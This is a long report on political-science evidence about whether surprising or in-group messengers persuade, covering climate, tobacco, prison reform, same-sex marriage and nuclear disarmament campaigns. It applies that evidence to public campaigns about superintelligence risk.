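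Motta and colleagues emphasize the contrast between the soldier's security article and the baseball article. Among the most conservative people, the predicted share who believed that humans are warming the planet was 16 percent after reading the baseball article and 38 percent after reading the soldier's. That is a large difference for one short article, but it combines the effect of the soldier with the effect of what he wrote. It is fairer to compare the soldier with the scientist who wrote about the same danger, and that difference can be calculated from the published coefficients.

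| Article | Humans are causing the warming | Climate change is very or extremely dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Baseball | 16% | 19% |
| Scientist on the environment | 32% | 23% |
| Soldier on the environment | 31% | 19% |
| Scientist on national security | 37% | 27% |
| Soldier on national security | 38% | 31% |

*Predicted answers of the most conservative readers.*

The soldier was only one point more effective than the scientist at convincing readers that humans are causing the warming. Almost all of the 22-point gain therefore came from reading about climate change, and perhaps some of it from reading about national security. The soldier raised slightly more concern than the scientist when writing about security and slightly less when writing about the environment, but both differences are too small to distinguish from chance. The predictions also come from a model that fits one smooth curve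 from the most liberal readers to the most conservative, so they are less certain than a simple count of answers would be.

None of the articles changed conservatives' support for four climate policies, including limits on power plant emissions and tougher fuel standards. Motta and colleagues point out that the articles didn't advocate a particular policy. Bolsen's appeals did, but having military leaders deliver them made little difference to support for that policy.

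### A campaign in two congressional districts

People in survey experiments agree to read what the researcher gives them, which voters rarely do. Matthew Goldberg and three colleagues tested unexpected messengers in ordinary life by running a month of online videos aimed at Republicans. The speakers were a retired Air Force general, an evangelical climate scientist and Inglis. The Christian Science Monitor's *GOP group aims to educate fellow Republicans on climate change* reports that Inglis has worked on climate ads aimed at Republicans. The Journalist's Resource's *After an experimental online advertising campaign, Republicans shifted their views* describes the speakers as trusted messengers who delivered facts about climate science.

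The researchers chose two competitive congressional districts, Missouri's second and Georgia's seventh, because both had a solid mix of Republicans and Democrats, according to Good Morning America's *Tailoring climate change messaging for conservatives could shift understanding of crisis*. An advertising software company then used statistical models to find conservatives with middling views on climate change. It showed them the videos as often as possible in selected ZIP codes, Grist reported. The experiment did not target people who firmly reject climate science, so the results provide little evidence about how to persuade them.

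The researchers surveyed 1,600 people in the districts about their views before and after the campaign. Basis' *How Trusted Messengers in Digital Ads Can Overcome Climate Change Skepticism*, an advertising company's account of the campaign, explains that pollsters also surveyed a control group. The comparison helps separate the campaign's effect from that of other events in the same month, such as a heat wave or a speech by the president. For example, if belief in global warming rose from 50 to 58 percent where the videos ran and from 50 to 51 percent elsewhere, the campaign's estimated effect would be 7 points, the difference between the two changes.

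Basis reports that belief among targeted Republicans also rose by seven points. Basis sells advertising and so has an interest in reporting such an increase, but *Tailored messaging increases understanding of climate change* (2021) also describes an improvement of several percentage points in Republicans' understanding of the dangers of climate change, and says the campaign convinced many of them that humans are responsible.

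A gain of that size is near the limit of what a survey like this can detect. If the 1,600 people were split evenly between test and control areas, and half of each group were Republicans, the margin of error on a single comparison of Republicans would be about 7 points. Surveying the same people twice can reduce that margin, because each person's answers are compared with their own earlier ones. But people in one ZIP code share local news and neighbors, so 400 people there provide less information than 400 scattered across the country.

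Even with this uncertainty, the campaign provides evidence that the survey experiments cannot. Videos from these speakers, shown repeatedly to carefully selected voters, can apparently change some Republicans' beliefs in everyday life, when those voters are also seeing other media. That may be the most useful finding in this literature for a campaign deciding how to spend its advertising budget.

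The experiment does not show that the speakers were responsible for the effect. Each delivered his or her own message, so speaker and content changed together, and people in the control areas saw no videos. The facts might have worked equally well from an unknown narrator, and repetition may have mattered more than the speakers or the facts. To test the speakers' influence, the researchers would have needed more groups of ZIP codes in which, say, a Democrat or an unnamed presenter read the same scripts.

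The three speakers also had different advantages. Inglis was a Republican who had lost office after taking this position. The general knew about security, and the evangelical scientist knew about the climate and shared a faith with many of the viewers. The Journalist's Resource noted that some Democrats changed their minds too. A shared party cannot explain that, but surprise or the facts in the videos could.

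### How large, and how lasting?

Most attempts to change Americans' views on climate change have much smaller effects. The meta-analysis *Influencing climate change attitudes in the United States* (Rode, Dent and colleagues, 2021) combined 396 results from 76 experiments with 76,033 participants. The average effect was 0.08 standard deviations. At that size, a random person who saw a message would hold stronger climate views than a random person who didn't about 52 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if the messages had no effect.

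They also estimated that the true effect in a new experiment would usually fall between -0.04 and 0.19. In Bolsen's experiment, Republican leaders had an effect of 0.37 on Republicans, far above that range. A subgroup can differ from the whole, but positive results from small groups also tend to be exaggerated, because with 55 readers an estimated effect has to be large to stand out from chance.

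Rode and colleagues found that the effect of messages about climate change did not differ reliably between liberals and conservatives, or between types of message. They sorted messages mostly by content, such as science, emotion, the economy or national security, so this does not directly compare speakers. But it is evidence against the idea that a message tailored to conservatives will succeed where others fail. They also found that messages affected support for policy less than belief in climate change, and that messages designed to make people doubt climate change worked better than messages designed to convince them of it.

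A more recent megastudy, a single large experiment that tests many messages at once, found similar results. Researchers tested the ten most-cited strategies for climate messages on 13,544 Americans. The study was a registered report, so a journal reviewed the plan before the results existed and the researchers could not quietly omit a failure. Six strategies changed several attitudes by 1 to 4 percentage points, and the effects varied little by party. None of the ten increased donations to environmental causes.

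Another megastudy came closer to testing messengers. Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues (2026), in *A megastudy of behavioral interventions*, compared 17 ways of encouraging 31,324 Americans to campaign on climate change. In one, participants read that prominent Republicans such as Mitch McConnell had celebrated an infrastructure law alongside Joe Biden. The most consistently effective approach was to tell people that collective action works and feels good, which didn't depend on who was speaking and increased advocacy by up to 10 points. Appeals to keeping America's natural treasures pure also did well, even among Republicans.

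Other researchers have tried matching environmental messages or their sources to conservatives and found no benefit. *Megastudy testing 20 information interventions to strengthen trust in climate scientists* mentions a 2025 registered report in which tailored messages did not increase American conservatives' trust in scientists. Together, these results suggest that a good messenger might add a few points to a campaign among people who are open to persuasion, but it would be a mistake to expect 20 points based on the soldier's article.

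Little is known about how long those few points last. Motta and colleagues surveyed people immediately after they read the articles, and warn that readers may forget such messages within days. Goldberg's survey followed a month of repeated videos, which is a more demanding test, but it cannot show what viewers believed the next year. The best evidence on duration comes from Berinsky's experiment on health care, where the Republican correction lost about 10 points within a week. A campaign that relies on a single striking interview should probably expect a similar decline.

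### Surprise or shared party?

Benegal and Scruggs found that Republicans persuaded readers of both parties, which suggests that surprising speakers are more persuasive. Bolsen's results lean toward shared party as the explanation, because Republican leaders shifted Republicans' views but had no clear effect on Democrats, even where Democrats' views could have shifted further. Neither experiment provides strong enough evidence to dismiss the other, and both effects may be real.

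Readers' dislike of the other party may also matter. In Bolsen's experiment, Republicans who read the environmental appeal from Democratic leaders rated the hoax claim 0.60 points higher than those who read it from "some groups". Naming Republican leaders instead lowered the rating by only 0.16 points. So most of the gap between the two parties' leaders came from the increase under Democratic leaders, which a campaign could have avoided by naming nobody. But Democratic leaders had no such effect with the security appeal, so the increase may be a fluke.

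Many writers blame Republican politicians and the fossil fuel industry for turning conservatives against climate science. The Breakthrough Institute's *How Liberal Elites Have Cued Climate Polarization* argues that liberal leaders' statements also contributed, by leading Republicans to see climate change as a liberal cause. If that is right, an unexpected messenger helps partly by replacing an expected one whom the audience dislikes.

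### Why AI may be different

Americans had been divided over climate change for years before these experiments. Surveys had found that 95 percent of liberal Democrats but only 40 percent of conservative Republicans believed humans were causing it. Rode and Ditto (2021) observed that concern had recently grown largely among Democrats. A Republican who accepted the science was therefore breaking with a well-known party position.

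In September 2026, both parties in Congress were still divided internally over AI catastrophe. A Republican who warns about it breaks with Trump but not with a long-settled party line, and voters who have no firm expectation cannot be very surprised. They may also have less reason to resist, because a conservative who has never argued about superintelligence doesn't have to admit having been wrong about it. A plain warning from an engineer might therefore persuade him as much as one from a senator. Compared with climate, a campaign may gain less from its choice of messenger and more from the message itself.

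Voters are firmly divided by party over climate change but not yet over AI risk. If they hear about AI risk mainly from well-known partisans, they may come to see it as one party's cause. Recruiting speakers from both parties early could help prevent this, but the climate experiments cannot show whether it would, because their participants had already taken sides on climate change.

Climate messengers can also point to an unusually strong scientific consensus, since about 97 percent of climate scientists agree that humans are warming the planet. A Republican who corrects a false claim is therefore vouching for something his listeners can check. A warning that AI could kill or permanently overpower humanity is a forecast about systems that do not yet exist, and specialists disagree about it. Listeners have to rely more on the speaker's judgment, and a soldier or congressman may be no better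 than anyone else at judging the risk.

Campaigns against superintelligence usually want a law, and climate messages have had the most trouble changing support for laws. Rode and colleagues suspect that cost is one reason, since people particularly dislike policies presented as taxes. Voters might accept a ban on a technology that nobody has built yet more easily than a carbon tax, because the ban would not raise their fuel bills. But people trying to create doubt might also tell them that a ban would hand the future to China.

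## Unlikely allies in tobacco control, criminal justice and marriage equality

Experiments that vary who delivers a message rarely follow people for more than a few weeks, whereas political campaigns can last for decades and end in new laws. Campaigns against smoking, long prison sentences and bans on same-sex marriage all gained famous supporters from the other side. Their effect is hard to isolate because much else was changing at the same time, and nobody can observe what would have happened without them.

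### A surgeon general, a lobbyist and an heir

C. Everett Koop was a pediatric surgeon, an evangelical Christian and a leading opponent of abortion when Ronald Reagan nominated him in 1981 as surgeon general, the government's chief spokesman on health. Democrats, journalists and many public health specialists fiercely opposed him, according to the obituary *Everett Koop*, and a New York Times editorial called him "Dr. Unqualified". But the tobacco companies assumed he would be harmless, according to KevinMD's *C. Everett Koop's fearless fight against the tobacco industry* (2025). Reagan had once appeared in cigarette advertisements, and Koop's chief sponsor in the Senate was Jesse Helms of North Carolina, a tobacco state.

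In February 1982 Koop called smoking "the chief preventable cause of death in our society". Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *God-Fearing Surgeon General* notes that other Reagan officials were explaining to Congress that month how they would shrink the government's role. In 1984 Koop condemned the tobacco industry, and his campaign offended Helms and other conservatives, according to The New Republic's *C. Everett Koop Obituary*. Geisel School of Medicine's *C. Everett Koop* says that he continued even after the White House gave in to the industry and withdrew its support.

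Koop surprised people because they had misjudged him, not because he had changed his mind. The National Library of Medicine's *Tobacco, Second-Hand Smoke, and the Campaign for a Smoke-Free America* reports that he had persuaded his father to give up a three-pack-a-day habit. In an interview in the library's collection, he said he had come to Washington with a label that didn't fit. He was also a doctor with decades of research behind him, and surgeons general had warned about smoking since 1964, so his warning might have persuaded even people who had no expectations of him.

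Federal surveys found that 42 percent of American adults smoked in 1965, 33 percent in 1980 and 25.5 percent in 1990. Smoking fell by about 0.6 percentage points a year before Koop took office and by almost 0.8 points a year in the 1980s. He may have contributed to the faster decline, but Congress also doubled the federal cigarette tax in 1983, and cities and employers were starting to restrict smoking. Every American had the same surgeon general, so there is no comparison group to separate his influence from other causes.

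Victor Crawford could tell the public how the tobacco industry lobbied because, unlike Koop, he had done it himself. He was a former Maryland legislator who lobbied for the Tobacco Institute, the industry's trade association, from 1986 to 1991, according to LittleSis' *Victor L Crawford*. He earned up to $200 an hour persuading old friends in the legislature to drop anti-smoking measures, the Los Angeles Times (1995) reported. After smoking gave him cancer, he described the industry's lobbying methods to journalists and appeared in anti-smoking advertisements. In August 1995 he joined President Clinton in the Oval Office and said, "I fooled a lot of people, and kids, I fooled myself, too," The Spokesman-Review reported.

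Crawford's account of how lobbyists worked would have been useful coming from anyone who had done the job. He was also dying and had little to gain by lying, though he may have been angry at the industry. He was helping to promote a policy that Clinton had already announced that same week, which set rules on tobacco advertising and sales to minors. The Supreme Court ruled in 2000 that the Food and Drug Administration had no authority to regulate tobacco, and Congress did not grant that authority until 2009.

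Patrick Reynolds was a grandson of the founder of the R. J. Reynolds tobacco company, but he had no inside knowledge. In 1986 he told a House subcommittee that his father had died of emphysema after years of heavy smoking, and he endorsed a ban on all cigarette advertising, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Congress Urged to Prohibit All Cigarette Ads*. One half-brother feared that their father and grandfather would "spin in their graves", the Los Angeles Times reported in 1994.

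Reynolds had sold his shares in 1979, so he risked his family's goodwill but not his income. His relatives worried that their own shares would lose value, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Heir Of Rjr Founder Fights Smoking*, though he said the price rose. His testimony made him nationally known, but Congress never passed the ban, which suggests that an unexpected witness can attract a lot of attention without changing many votes.

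### How conservatives changed course on prisons

For decades, most American conservatives campaigned for longer prison sentences, but many of them later changed course. *Prison Break* (2016), by the political scientists David Dagan and Steven Teles, attributes the change mainly to twenty years of relationship-building among Christian conservatives, senior Republicans, libertarian think tanks and funders, according to Washington Monthly's *How Do You Get Ideologues to Change Their Minds* (2016).

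These reformers criticized prisons on conservative grounds instead of asking other conservatives to adopt progressive arguments. Dagan and Teles call this an "indigenous" critique, according to a review in the magazine Reason. A conservative could argue, for example, that prisons were an expensive government program with poor results, or that Christians ought to believe in redemption.

Dagan and Teles call the most important step "identity vouching", a term they borrow from the Yale law professor Dan Kahan. A respected member of a political group assures the others that they can hold a new position and still belong. One organization that did this was Right on Crime, launched in 2010 by the Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative think tank. Newt Gingrich, a former Republican speaker of the House, and Edwin Meese, Reagan's former attorney general, signed its statement of principles.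 It was hard to accuse a Republican legislator of being a liberal for agreeing with Meese.

Texas changed its policy three years before Right on Crime was founded. In 2007 forecasters expected the state to need about 17,000 more prison beds within five years. Its Republican-led legislature instead put about $241 million into treatment and alternatives to prison. Right on Crime cannot have caused that reform, but it could cite Texas when legislators elsewhere worried about looking weak. By 2016 Texas and Georgia were among the conservative states leading the effort to curb prison growth, according to the Miller Center's *Prison Break*.

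Other things also made reform easier. Crime had been falling since the early 1990s, so voters were less afraid, and the 2008 recession left states short of money. Some states run by Democrats also reduced their prison populations, without conservatives vouching for reform. Dagan and Teles offer a plausible account of how conservatives changed their position, but one movement's history cannot show what would have happened if nobody had vouched for reform.

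### Permission without persuasion

Identity vouching suggests that an unlikely ally can change policy without changing public opinion. The ally may instead make it safer for other people with influence over policy, such as politicians, officials and donors, to say what they already think.

Suppose five legislators privately favor shorter sentences and, to use invented numbers, value reform at 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 units. A legislator who supports reform publicly faces 6 units of political trouble, minus 1 for each respected colleague who has already done so. Each legislator will speak up if the value they place on reform is at least as great as the trouble.

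At first all five legislators stay silent, because even the strongest supporter of reform would lose 6 to gain 5 by speaking. Then a respected conservative from outside the group endorses reform. The loss falls to 5, so the strongest supporter joins. That lowers the loss to 4, so the second joins, and so on until all five have spoken, though no legislator or voter has changed their mind about prisons.

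Support that spreads this way can also collapse without anyone changing their mind. If a party leader attacks reform and adds 2 units to everyone's cost, the two least committed legislators withdraw. The others then have fewer allies and higher costs, so they withdraw too, until only the original ally is left.

This mechanism gives campaigns a different reason to care about what happens to an ally. An ally's sacrifice may impress voters, but it can also scare off other politicians. Bob Inglis's primary defeat may make him more credible on climate change, but it also gave other Republicans a reason to keep quiet. A campaign that wants more politicians to speak up may benefit more from an ally who wins reelection than from one who loses.

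Conservative support for prison reform proved fragile, though not quite in the way Teles feared. In a July 2016 interview, which David Frum published as *The Precarious New Republican Orthodoxy Crime* (2016), he and Frum discussed how Donald Trump's rise might end the movement. Trump had campaigned on law and order, but in 2018 he signed the First Step Act, which shortened some federal sentences. The clearer reversals came later, in the states. Louisiana reduced many sentences in 2017, then in 2024 abolished parole for nearly everyone convicted of future crimes. Legislators may have been responding to the sharp rise in murders in 2020 rather than to a loss of their party's permission to support reform.

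### Republicans who endorsed same-sex marriage

Ted Olson represented George W. Bush in the Supreme Court case that settled the 2000 election, and later served as his solicitor general. In 2009 he joined David Boies, his opponent in that case, in a lawsuit against California's ban on same-sex marriage. Ken Mehlman managed Bush's 2004 campaign, the year eleven states voted to ban same-sex marriage in the November election, and later chaired the Republican Party. He announced in 2010 that he was gay, and in 2013 helped recruit more than a hundred prominent Republicans to sign a brief asking the Supreme Court to allow same-sex marriage. That March, Senator Rob Portman of Ohio also endorsed same-sex marriage, explaining that his son was gay.

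All three surprised people, but for different reasons. Olson had no obvious personal stake, so a listener might suppose that the legal arguments had convinced him. Portman's explanation made his change of heart easy to believe, but it was weaker evidence for people without a gay child, who could attribute the change to a father's love. Mehlman's brief comes closest to identity vouching, because each Republican signed it alongside a hundred others. However, few of them were sitting members of Congress, so most did not risk losing an election.

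If Portman's endorsement of same-sex marriage made it easier for other politicians to endorse it, more of them should have done so soon afterward. Two more Republican senators did so that year, and around ten Democratic senators did so within about a month. A Democrat from a conservative state could now point to a Republican who agreed. But the Supreme Court was hearing two marriage cases that March, so many senators would have faced the question anyway. In 2022 twelve Republican senators, including Portman, voted to protect same-sex marriages in federal law. By then a large majority of Americans supported such marriages, and Republicans had less need for a colleague to endorse them first.

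Public support for same-sex marriage grew from 35 percent in 2006 to 61 percent in 2016, according to a summary of *Listen, we need to talk*, a book by the political scientists Brian Harrison and Melissa Michelson. On the publisher's site, OUPblog, they attribute some of the increase to younger people replacing older ones, and some to people seeing more gay men and lesbians in the media and in their own lives. The three Republicans may have sped up the change among their own supporters, but they can't explain a 26-point increase.

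### Messages from the listener's own group

Harrison and Michelson ran 14 experiments between 2011 and 2014 to test whether people become more supportive of gay rights when someone from their own group expresses support. They called the method "dissonant identity priming", according to Skidmore College's *Gender attitude changers* (2017). It involves reminding people of an identity they share with a speaker, then surprising them with that speaker's opinion. The table shows four comparisons from their article for the political science site Good Authority.

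| Audience | Message from the audience's group | Comparison | Difference in support for same-sex marriage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religious people | Statement from a reverend | Same statement from a citizen | 11 points |
| Green Bay Packers fans | Statement from former Packers player LeRoy Butler | Same statement from the rapper Jay-Z | 14 points |
| Football fans | Statement from Baltimore Ravens player Brendan Ayanbadejo | Same statement from an unnamed source | More than 10 points |
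| Black residents of the Atlanta area | Black caller who mentioned President Obama's support | Non-Black caller | About 13 points |

The Packers experiment is the most informative, because it included people who were not fans. They responded no differently to Butler than to Jay-Z. Many of them probably didn't expect a football player to endorse same-sex marriage either, so surprise alone doesn't seem to have been enough. But Jay-Z's support may have surprised them just as much. The experiment also had no group that read an unattributed statement, so it cannot show whether either man changed their views.

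The Atlanta result is harder to interpret. The callers differed in race, and only the Black callers' script mentioned Obama, so either difference could explain the gap. Some people may also have told a caller what they thought the caller wanted to hear.

None of the four comparisons included a member of the group who said what everyone expected, so they suggest that a shared identity can help, but not that surprise adds to the effect. The effects are much larger than the few points that climate campaigns usually achieve, perhaps because Harrison and Michelson asked for people's opinions during the same conversation. They report that the experiments worked only "most of the time". In separate fundraising experiments for a gay rights organization, callers who said they were gay or lesbian were less effective than callers who were straight or did not mention their sexuality.

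### The retracted canvassing study

In December 2014, *Science* published a study that seemed to show the opposite. *When contact changes minds* (LaCour and Green, 2014) reported that gay and straight canvassers were equally able to win support for same-sex marriage at first, but that only the gay canvassers' effects lasted. The study described conversations between 41 canvassers and 972 voters. "You forget the message, but you remember the messenger," Michael LaCour said in UCLA Health's *As gay marriage gains voter acceptance, UCLA–Columbia study illuminates one possible reason*.

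The political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla admired the study and wanted to extend it. When far fewer people responded to their pilot survey than LaCour had reported for his, they called the survey firm they believed he had used, which had never heard of the project. With Peter Aronow, they then examined the data LaCour had posted. *Irregularities in LaCour (2014)* (Broockman, Kalla and Aronow, 2015) showed that the voters' initial feelings toward gay people were statistically indistinguishable from those in a 2012 national survey, although the voters supposedly all came from Los Angeles County. Their later answers looked as if someone had added random noise to the first ones.

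Donald Green, LaCour's co-author, asked Science to retract the study. In McNutt (2015), *Editorial retraction*, the journal's editor explained that LaCour had misrepresented payments to participants and the study's funding, and had not produced the original survey data. LaCour did not agree to the retraction. Campaigners had already adopted the study as a model, but there were now no data to support the claim that a messenger's identity makes persuasion last.

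Broockman and Kalla (2016) then ran their own experiment in Miami, on prejudice against transgender people. They randomly assigned 1,825 voters to a conversation about either this prejudice or recycling, and followed the 501 who came to the door. In the conversations about prejudice, canvassers asked voters to recall a time when others had judged them for being different, and to consider whether transgender people had similar experiences. These conversations lasted about ten minutes and raised voters' feelings toward transgender people by around 10 points on a 101-point scale. Voters were still more accepting three months later.

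The conversations also increased support for a law against discrimination, but only after the researchers explained the word "transgender" in their survey. The difference was 0.36 points at six weeks, on a scale from -3 to +3, and 0.30 points at three months. The three-month result was statistically significant only in a one-sided test, which looks for a change only in the expected direction.

Both transgender and other canvassers were effective, which contradicts the idea that only people directly affected by an issue can change minds for long. This does not prove that the two groups were equally effective, especially since only 15 of the 56 canvassers were transgender.

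A larger analysis, *Shared Demographic Characteristics Do Not Reliably Facilitate Persuasion in Interpersonal Conversations* (Broockman, Kalla and colleagues, 2024), combined 6,139 observations from eight experiments to test whether canvassers are more persuasive with voters who resemble them. In the canvassing experiments, a conversation changed attitudes by about 0.10 standard deviations on average. When the canvasser and voter were of the same race, the effect was only 0.007 larger, and the benefit was unlikely to be more than 0.06. Sharing the voter's age or gender made no measurable difference either. Four fifths of the academics and campaigners the researchers surveyed had expected shared race to help.

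One explanation is that conversation makes people think, and people who are thinking carefully pay less attention to who is speaking. Dave Fleischer, who led the canvassing program that LaCour claimed to have studied, found something similar. He told The Assembly that when his team called voters back months later, the voters remembered what they themselves had said and that the canvassers were nice, but not the canvasser's story.

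This may also be why Harrison and Michelson found such different results. A football fan who reads one sentence from LeRoy Butler has little to judge it by except Butler's name, whereas a voter who talks with someone for ten minutes has much more. The eight experiments mostly concerned social issues, though, and tested only demographic similarities, not the shared political ideology that Right on Crime relied on.

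## Security veterans, from nuclear disarmament to AI

Because nobody took Edwin Meese for a liberal, he could assure conservatives that shorter prison sentences were safe. Retired generals and cabinet secretaries have offered similar assurances about weapons. Twice in the past thirty years, prominent veterans of the Cold War called for the abolition of nuclear arms, and the second group made much more progress. Their campaigns are the closest precedent for the security veterans who signed the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence.

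### The general who planned the war

General George Lee Butler took over America's Strategic Air Command in 1991 and led its successor, Strategic Command, until he retired in 1994. His war plans covered about 12,000 targets, according to a Center for Public Integrity article on his memoir. In monthly drills for a massive nuclear attack, an official playing the president had about ten minutes to decide how to respond, and always asked Butler what to do.

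On December 4, 1996, Butler and Andrew Goodpaster, a former supreme commander of NATO, called for deep cuts in nuclear weapons and their eventual elimination. In *National Press Club Remarks*, Butler (1996) described his long journey away from supporting nuclear deterrence, the policy of preventing an attack by threatening to retaliate. The next day, 61 retired generals and admirals from 17 countries issued a similar appeal. Disarmament Diplomacy's *Pro-Nuclear-Weapon-Abolition statements by Retired Generals & Admirals* (1996) lists 19 Americans and 18 Russians among them.

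Both groups proposed intermediate steps rather than immediate disarmament. Butler and Goodpaster wanted countries to take their weapons off alert and store the warheads separately, and conceded that nobody could say whether or when complete elimination would be feasible. The 61 officers wanted the United States and Russia to cut their arsenals to between 1,000 and 1,500 warheads each. They thought abolition would require worldwide inspections and a procedure for forcibly stopping anyone who tried to build a bomb in secret.

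The White House replied within a day that deterrence would remain "the cornerstone" of American strategy, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *Over 60 retired military leaders call for nuclear weapons abolition* (1996). The record of a later U.S. Senate hearing on deterrence says the two appeals had caused "quite a controversy" (*Senate Hearing 105-159*). In February 1998 Butler helped present another appeal, from 117 civilian leaders in 46 countries, including Jimmy Carter and Mikhail Gorbachev (Cerniello, 1998). The Center for Public Integrity judged that the appeals did little to change American nuclear policy under the next three presidents.

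Butler knew things that outsiders did not, but his knowledge could not settle the argument, because people who agreed on the facts could still draw different conclusions. Franklin Miller, a Pentagon official who fought the military's targeting staff for access to the war plans, wrote a chapter of Butler's memoir. He too had found the plans full of errors. Planners had aimed so many weapons at the area around Moscow that the defense secretary, Dick Cheney, was astonished. Butler decided that deterrence itself was a delusion, but Miller thought officials should fix the plans, and he still favors a substantial arsenal.

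### Four statesmen in the Wall Street Journal

On January 4, 2007, George Shultz, William Perry, Henry Kissinger and Sam Nunn called in the Wall Street Journal for "a world free of nuclear weapons." Shultz and Kissinger had been Republican secretaries of state. Perry had been defense secretary under Bill Clinton, and Nunn was a Democrat who had chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee. Kissinger was probably the most surprising of the four, since he had made his name in 1957 with a book arguing that the United States could fight a limited nuclear war.

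Shultz, Perry and colleagues' *Toward a World without Nuclear Weapons* reprints this article and three later ones by the four. Butler had asked readers to see deterrence as a delusion, but the four wrote that nuclear weapons had been essential during the Cold War and that North Korea, Iran and the threat of nuclear terrorism had since made relying on them "increasingly hazardous and decreasingly effective". This explained their change of mind and let former officials agree without disowning their careers. They also reminded Republicans that Ronald Reagan had wanted to abolish nuclear weapons and had discussed it with Gorbachev at their 1986 summit in Reykjavik, so conservatives could support the goal and still consider themselves followers of Reagan.

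They proposed steps more modest than the goal, including giving leaders more warning time before a launch, reducing arsenals, ratifying a treaty against nuclear tests, and guarding uranium and plutonium more closely. A year later, they wrote in a second article that 14 former secretaries of state, secretaries of defense and national security advisers, including Colin Powell and Madeleine Albright, supported the project in general terms. Elder statesmen in 13 other countries published similar articles, and an organization that Nunn co-chaired coordinated the campaign.

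The Carnegie Endowment (2008) noted that earlier elder statesmen had mostly been ignored when they proposed disarmament. One was Paul Nitze, a main architect of American Cold War strategy, who proposed it in 1999 at age 92. The political scientists Martin Senn and Christoph Elhardt later tried to measure the difference in a 2014 paper, summarized in Peace Science Digest's *In Nuclear Disarmament Campaigns, the Messenger Matters*. They counted scholarly books and articles on nuclear disarmament from 1990 to 2011 and found that more than half appeared after the four began their campaign, in less than a quarter of the period. Butler's appeal had no comparable effect.

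Senn and Elhardt attribute much of the difference to the statesmen's reputation for competence and honor. But Butler had a similar reputation, and he had commanded the weapons himself. He also seems to have sacrificed more by speaking out, since he says he lost "innumerable friends". The four had other advantages that he lacked. They came from both parties, had an organization behind them, and wrote after North Korea had tested a bomb. Senn and Elhardt acknowledge that the timing helped. The comparison therefore can't show how much their reputations contributed, but it is a reason not to assume that the speaker who sacrifices most will be the most persuasive.

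### Respectable, but still armed

Both major presidential candidates endorsed nuclear abolition in 2008. In April 2009 Barack Obama told a crowd in Prague that the United States would seek a world without nuclear weapons, though the goal might not be reached in his lifetime. He met the four statesmen in the Oval Office the next month, and in 2010 his administration made disarmament an official goal of its nuclear policy. That December the Senate approved New START, a treaty with Russia that limited each side to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads.

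People who think the four succeeded point out that a president could now state a goal once associated with the peace movement and cite Kissinger when critics called it naive. The long list of endorsements supports this account. The four may not have changed Obama's mind, because he had written sympathetically about campus campaigns against the arms race as a student in 1983. But they may have made it easier for him to say what he already believed, as respected conservatives did for legislators who privately favored prison reform.

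Skeptics can point out that the United States still had 4,571 warheads in its stockpile in 2016. The arms analyst Hans Kristensen calculated that Obama had reduced the stockpile less than any other president since the Cold War, the Center for Public Integrity reported. The Senate never ratified the test ban that the four had asked for. By 2014 their momentum had "essentially been lost", according to *Re-thinking the Political Strategy for Nuclear Disarmament*, a paper published that year by the Singapore research institute RSIS. Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

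Skeptics can also ask why the four waited. When they proposed the policy, all of them had been out of office for about ten years or more, so they had neither the power to carry it out nor a job to lose. Butler's career is a partial answer. In 1989, when officials presented a plan to double the capacity of the country's warhead factories, he told them the military would cut its requirements by half. He later took part of the nuclear force off alert and dissolved Strategic Air Command, with the approval of Cheney and President George H. W. Bush. These decisions probably did more to shrink the nuclear enterprise than all the speeches he gave after he retired.

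The four also helped make the case for spending more on the weapons they hoped to abolish. In January 2010 they published a third article, *How to Protect Our Nuclear Deterrent*, which called for urgent investment in the laboratories that maintain American warheads. They argued that a smaller arsenal has to be reliable, and that verifying disarmament would require the laboratories' scientists. Some critics of the nuclear powers see this as part of a pattern in which a government can endorse abolition and keep buying missiles, because abolition always remains a distant vision.

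There is fairly good evidence that the four made abolition respectable for several years, but only weak evidence that they reduced the number of weapons. The evidence for reductions rests mostly on New START, for which Obama had to make major concessions.

### Why a hawk's support is informative

Hawks are politicians who favor military strength, and doves are those who prefer diplomacy and lower military spending. According to the earlier account of Nixon's opening to China, a leader who is not expected to support a policy can carry it out even when voters would not accept it from a known supporter. In *The Ratification Premium*, Kreps, Saunders and Schultz (2018) argue that a dove can usually carry out such a policy too, but must give up more to do so. They support this with a mathematical model and the histories of four arms treaties.

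In the model, a politician cares about prosperity at home and power abroad:

satisfaction = (1 − m) + g × m / (m + f)

Here m is the share of the country's resources spent on its military, f is the share its rival spends, and g is how much the politician values power, which is high for hawks. Suppose both countries spend 0.25, and a treaty would reduce both to 0.15. If the rival cheats, it stays at 0.25. The values of g and the spending levels below are invented, but the results follow from the formula.

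| Politician | No treaty | Treaty, rival complies | Treaty, rival cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dove (g = 0.64) | 1.07 | 1.17 | 1.09 |
| Moderate (g = 1) | 1.25 | 1.35 | 1.23 |
| Hawk (g = 1.44) | 1.47 | 1.57 | 1.39 |

The dove wanted to spend less anyway, so she prefers the treaty even if the rival cheats. Other politicians therefore can't infer from her signature whether the rival can be trusted. The hawk prefers the treaty only if the rival complies, so if he signs after seeing the intelligence, a moderate senator who has not seen it can conclude that the treaty is probably safe.

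A dovish president can borrow this credibility by persuading an informed hawk in the Senate to endorse her treaty. But the hawk knows that she needs him, and if he belongs to the other party he may also want her to fail. Suppose her failure is worth 0.15 to him. If the treaty is safe, he gains 0.10 from it and will want something worth another 0.05 to support it. If the rival is going to cheat, he loses 0.08 from the treaty and will want something worth 0.23. Other senators can therefore learn from his endorsement even when they know the president gave him something for it, because a small amount suggests that the treaty is safe.

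The payment should strengthen the country, since a senator who accepted a new bridge for his state would seem to have sold his judgment. Kreps and colleagues expect it to be military spending that the treaty does not restrict. The net reduction in arms may then be much smaller than the cuts in the treaty.

### What two Democratic presidents paid

In 1979 Jimmy Carter needed the Senate to approve SALT II, a treaty limiting Soviet and American long-range weapons. Nixon had won approval for its predecessor in 1972 by 88 votes to 2, but Carter had to bargain with Sam Nunn, a hawkish senator from Georgia who later became one of the four statesmen. In return for his support, Nunn wanted a larger defense budget than the military chiefs had asked for. Carter resisted, conceded part of the increase in October, and in December announced a rise of about 4 percent. Then the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan,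 and Carter withdrew the treaty.

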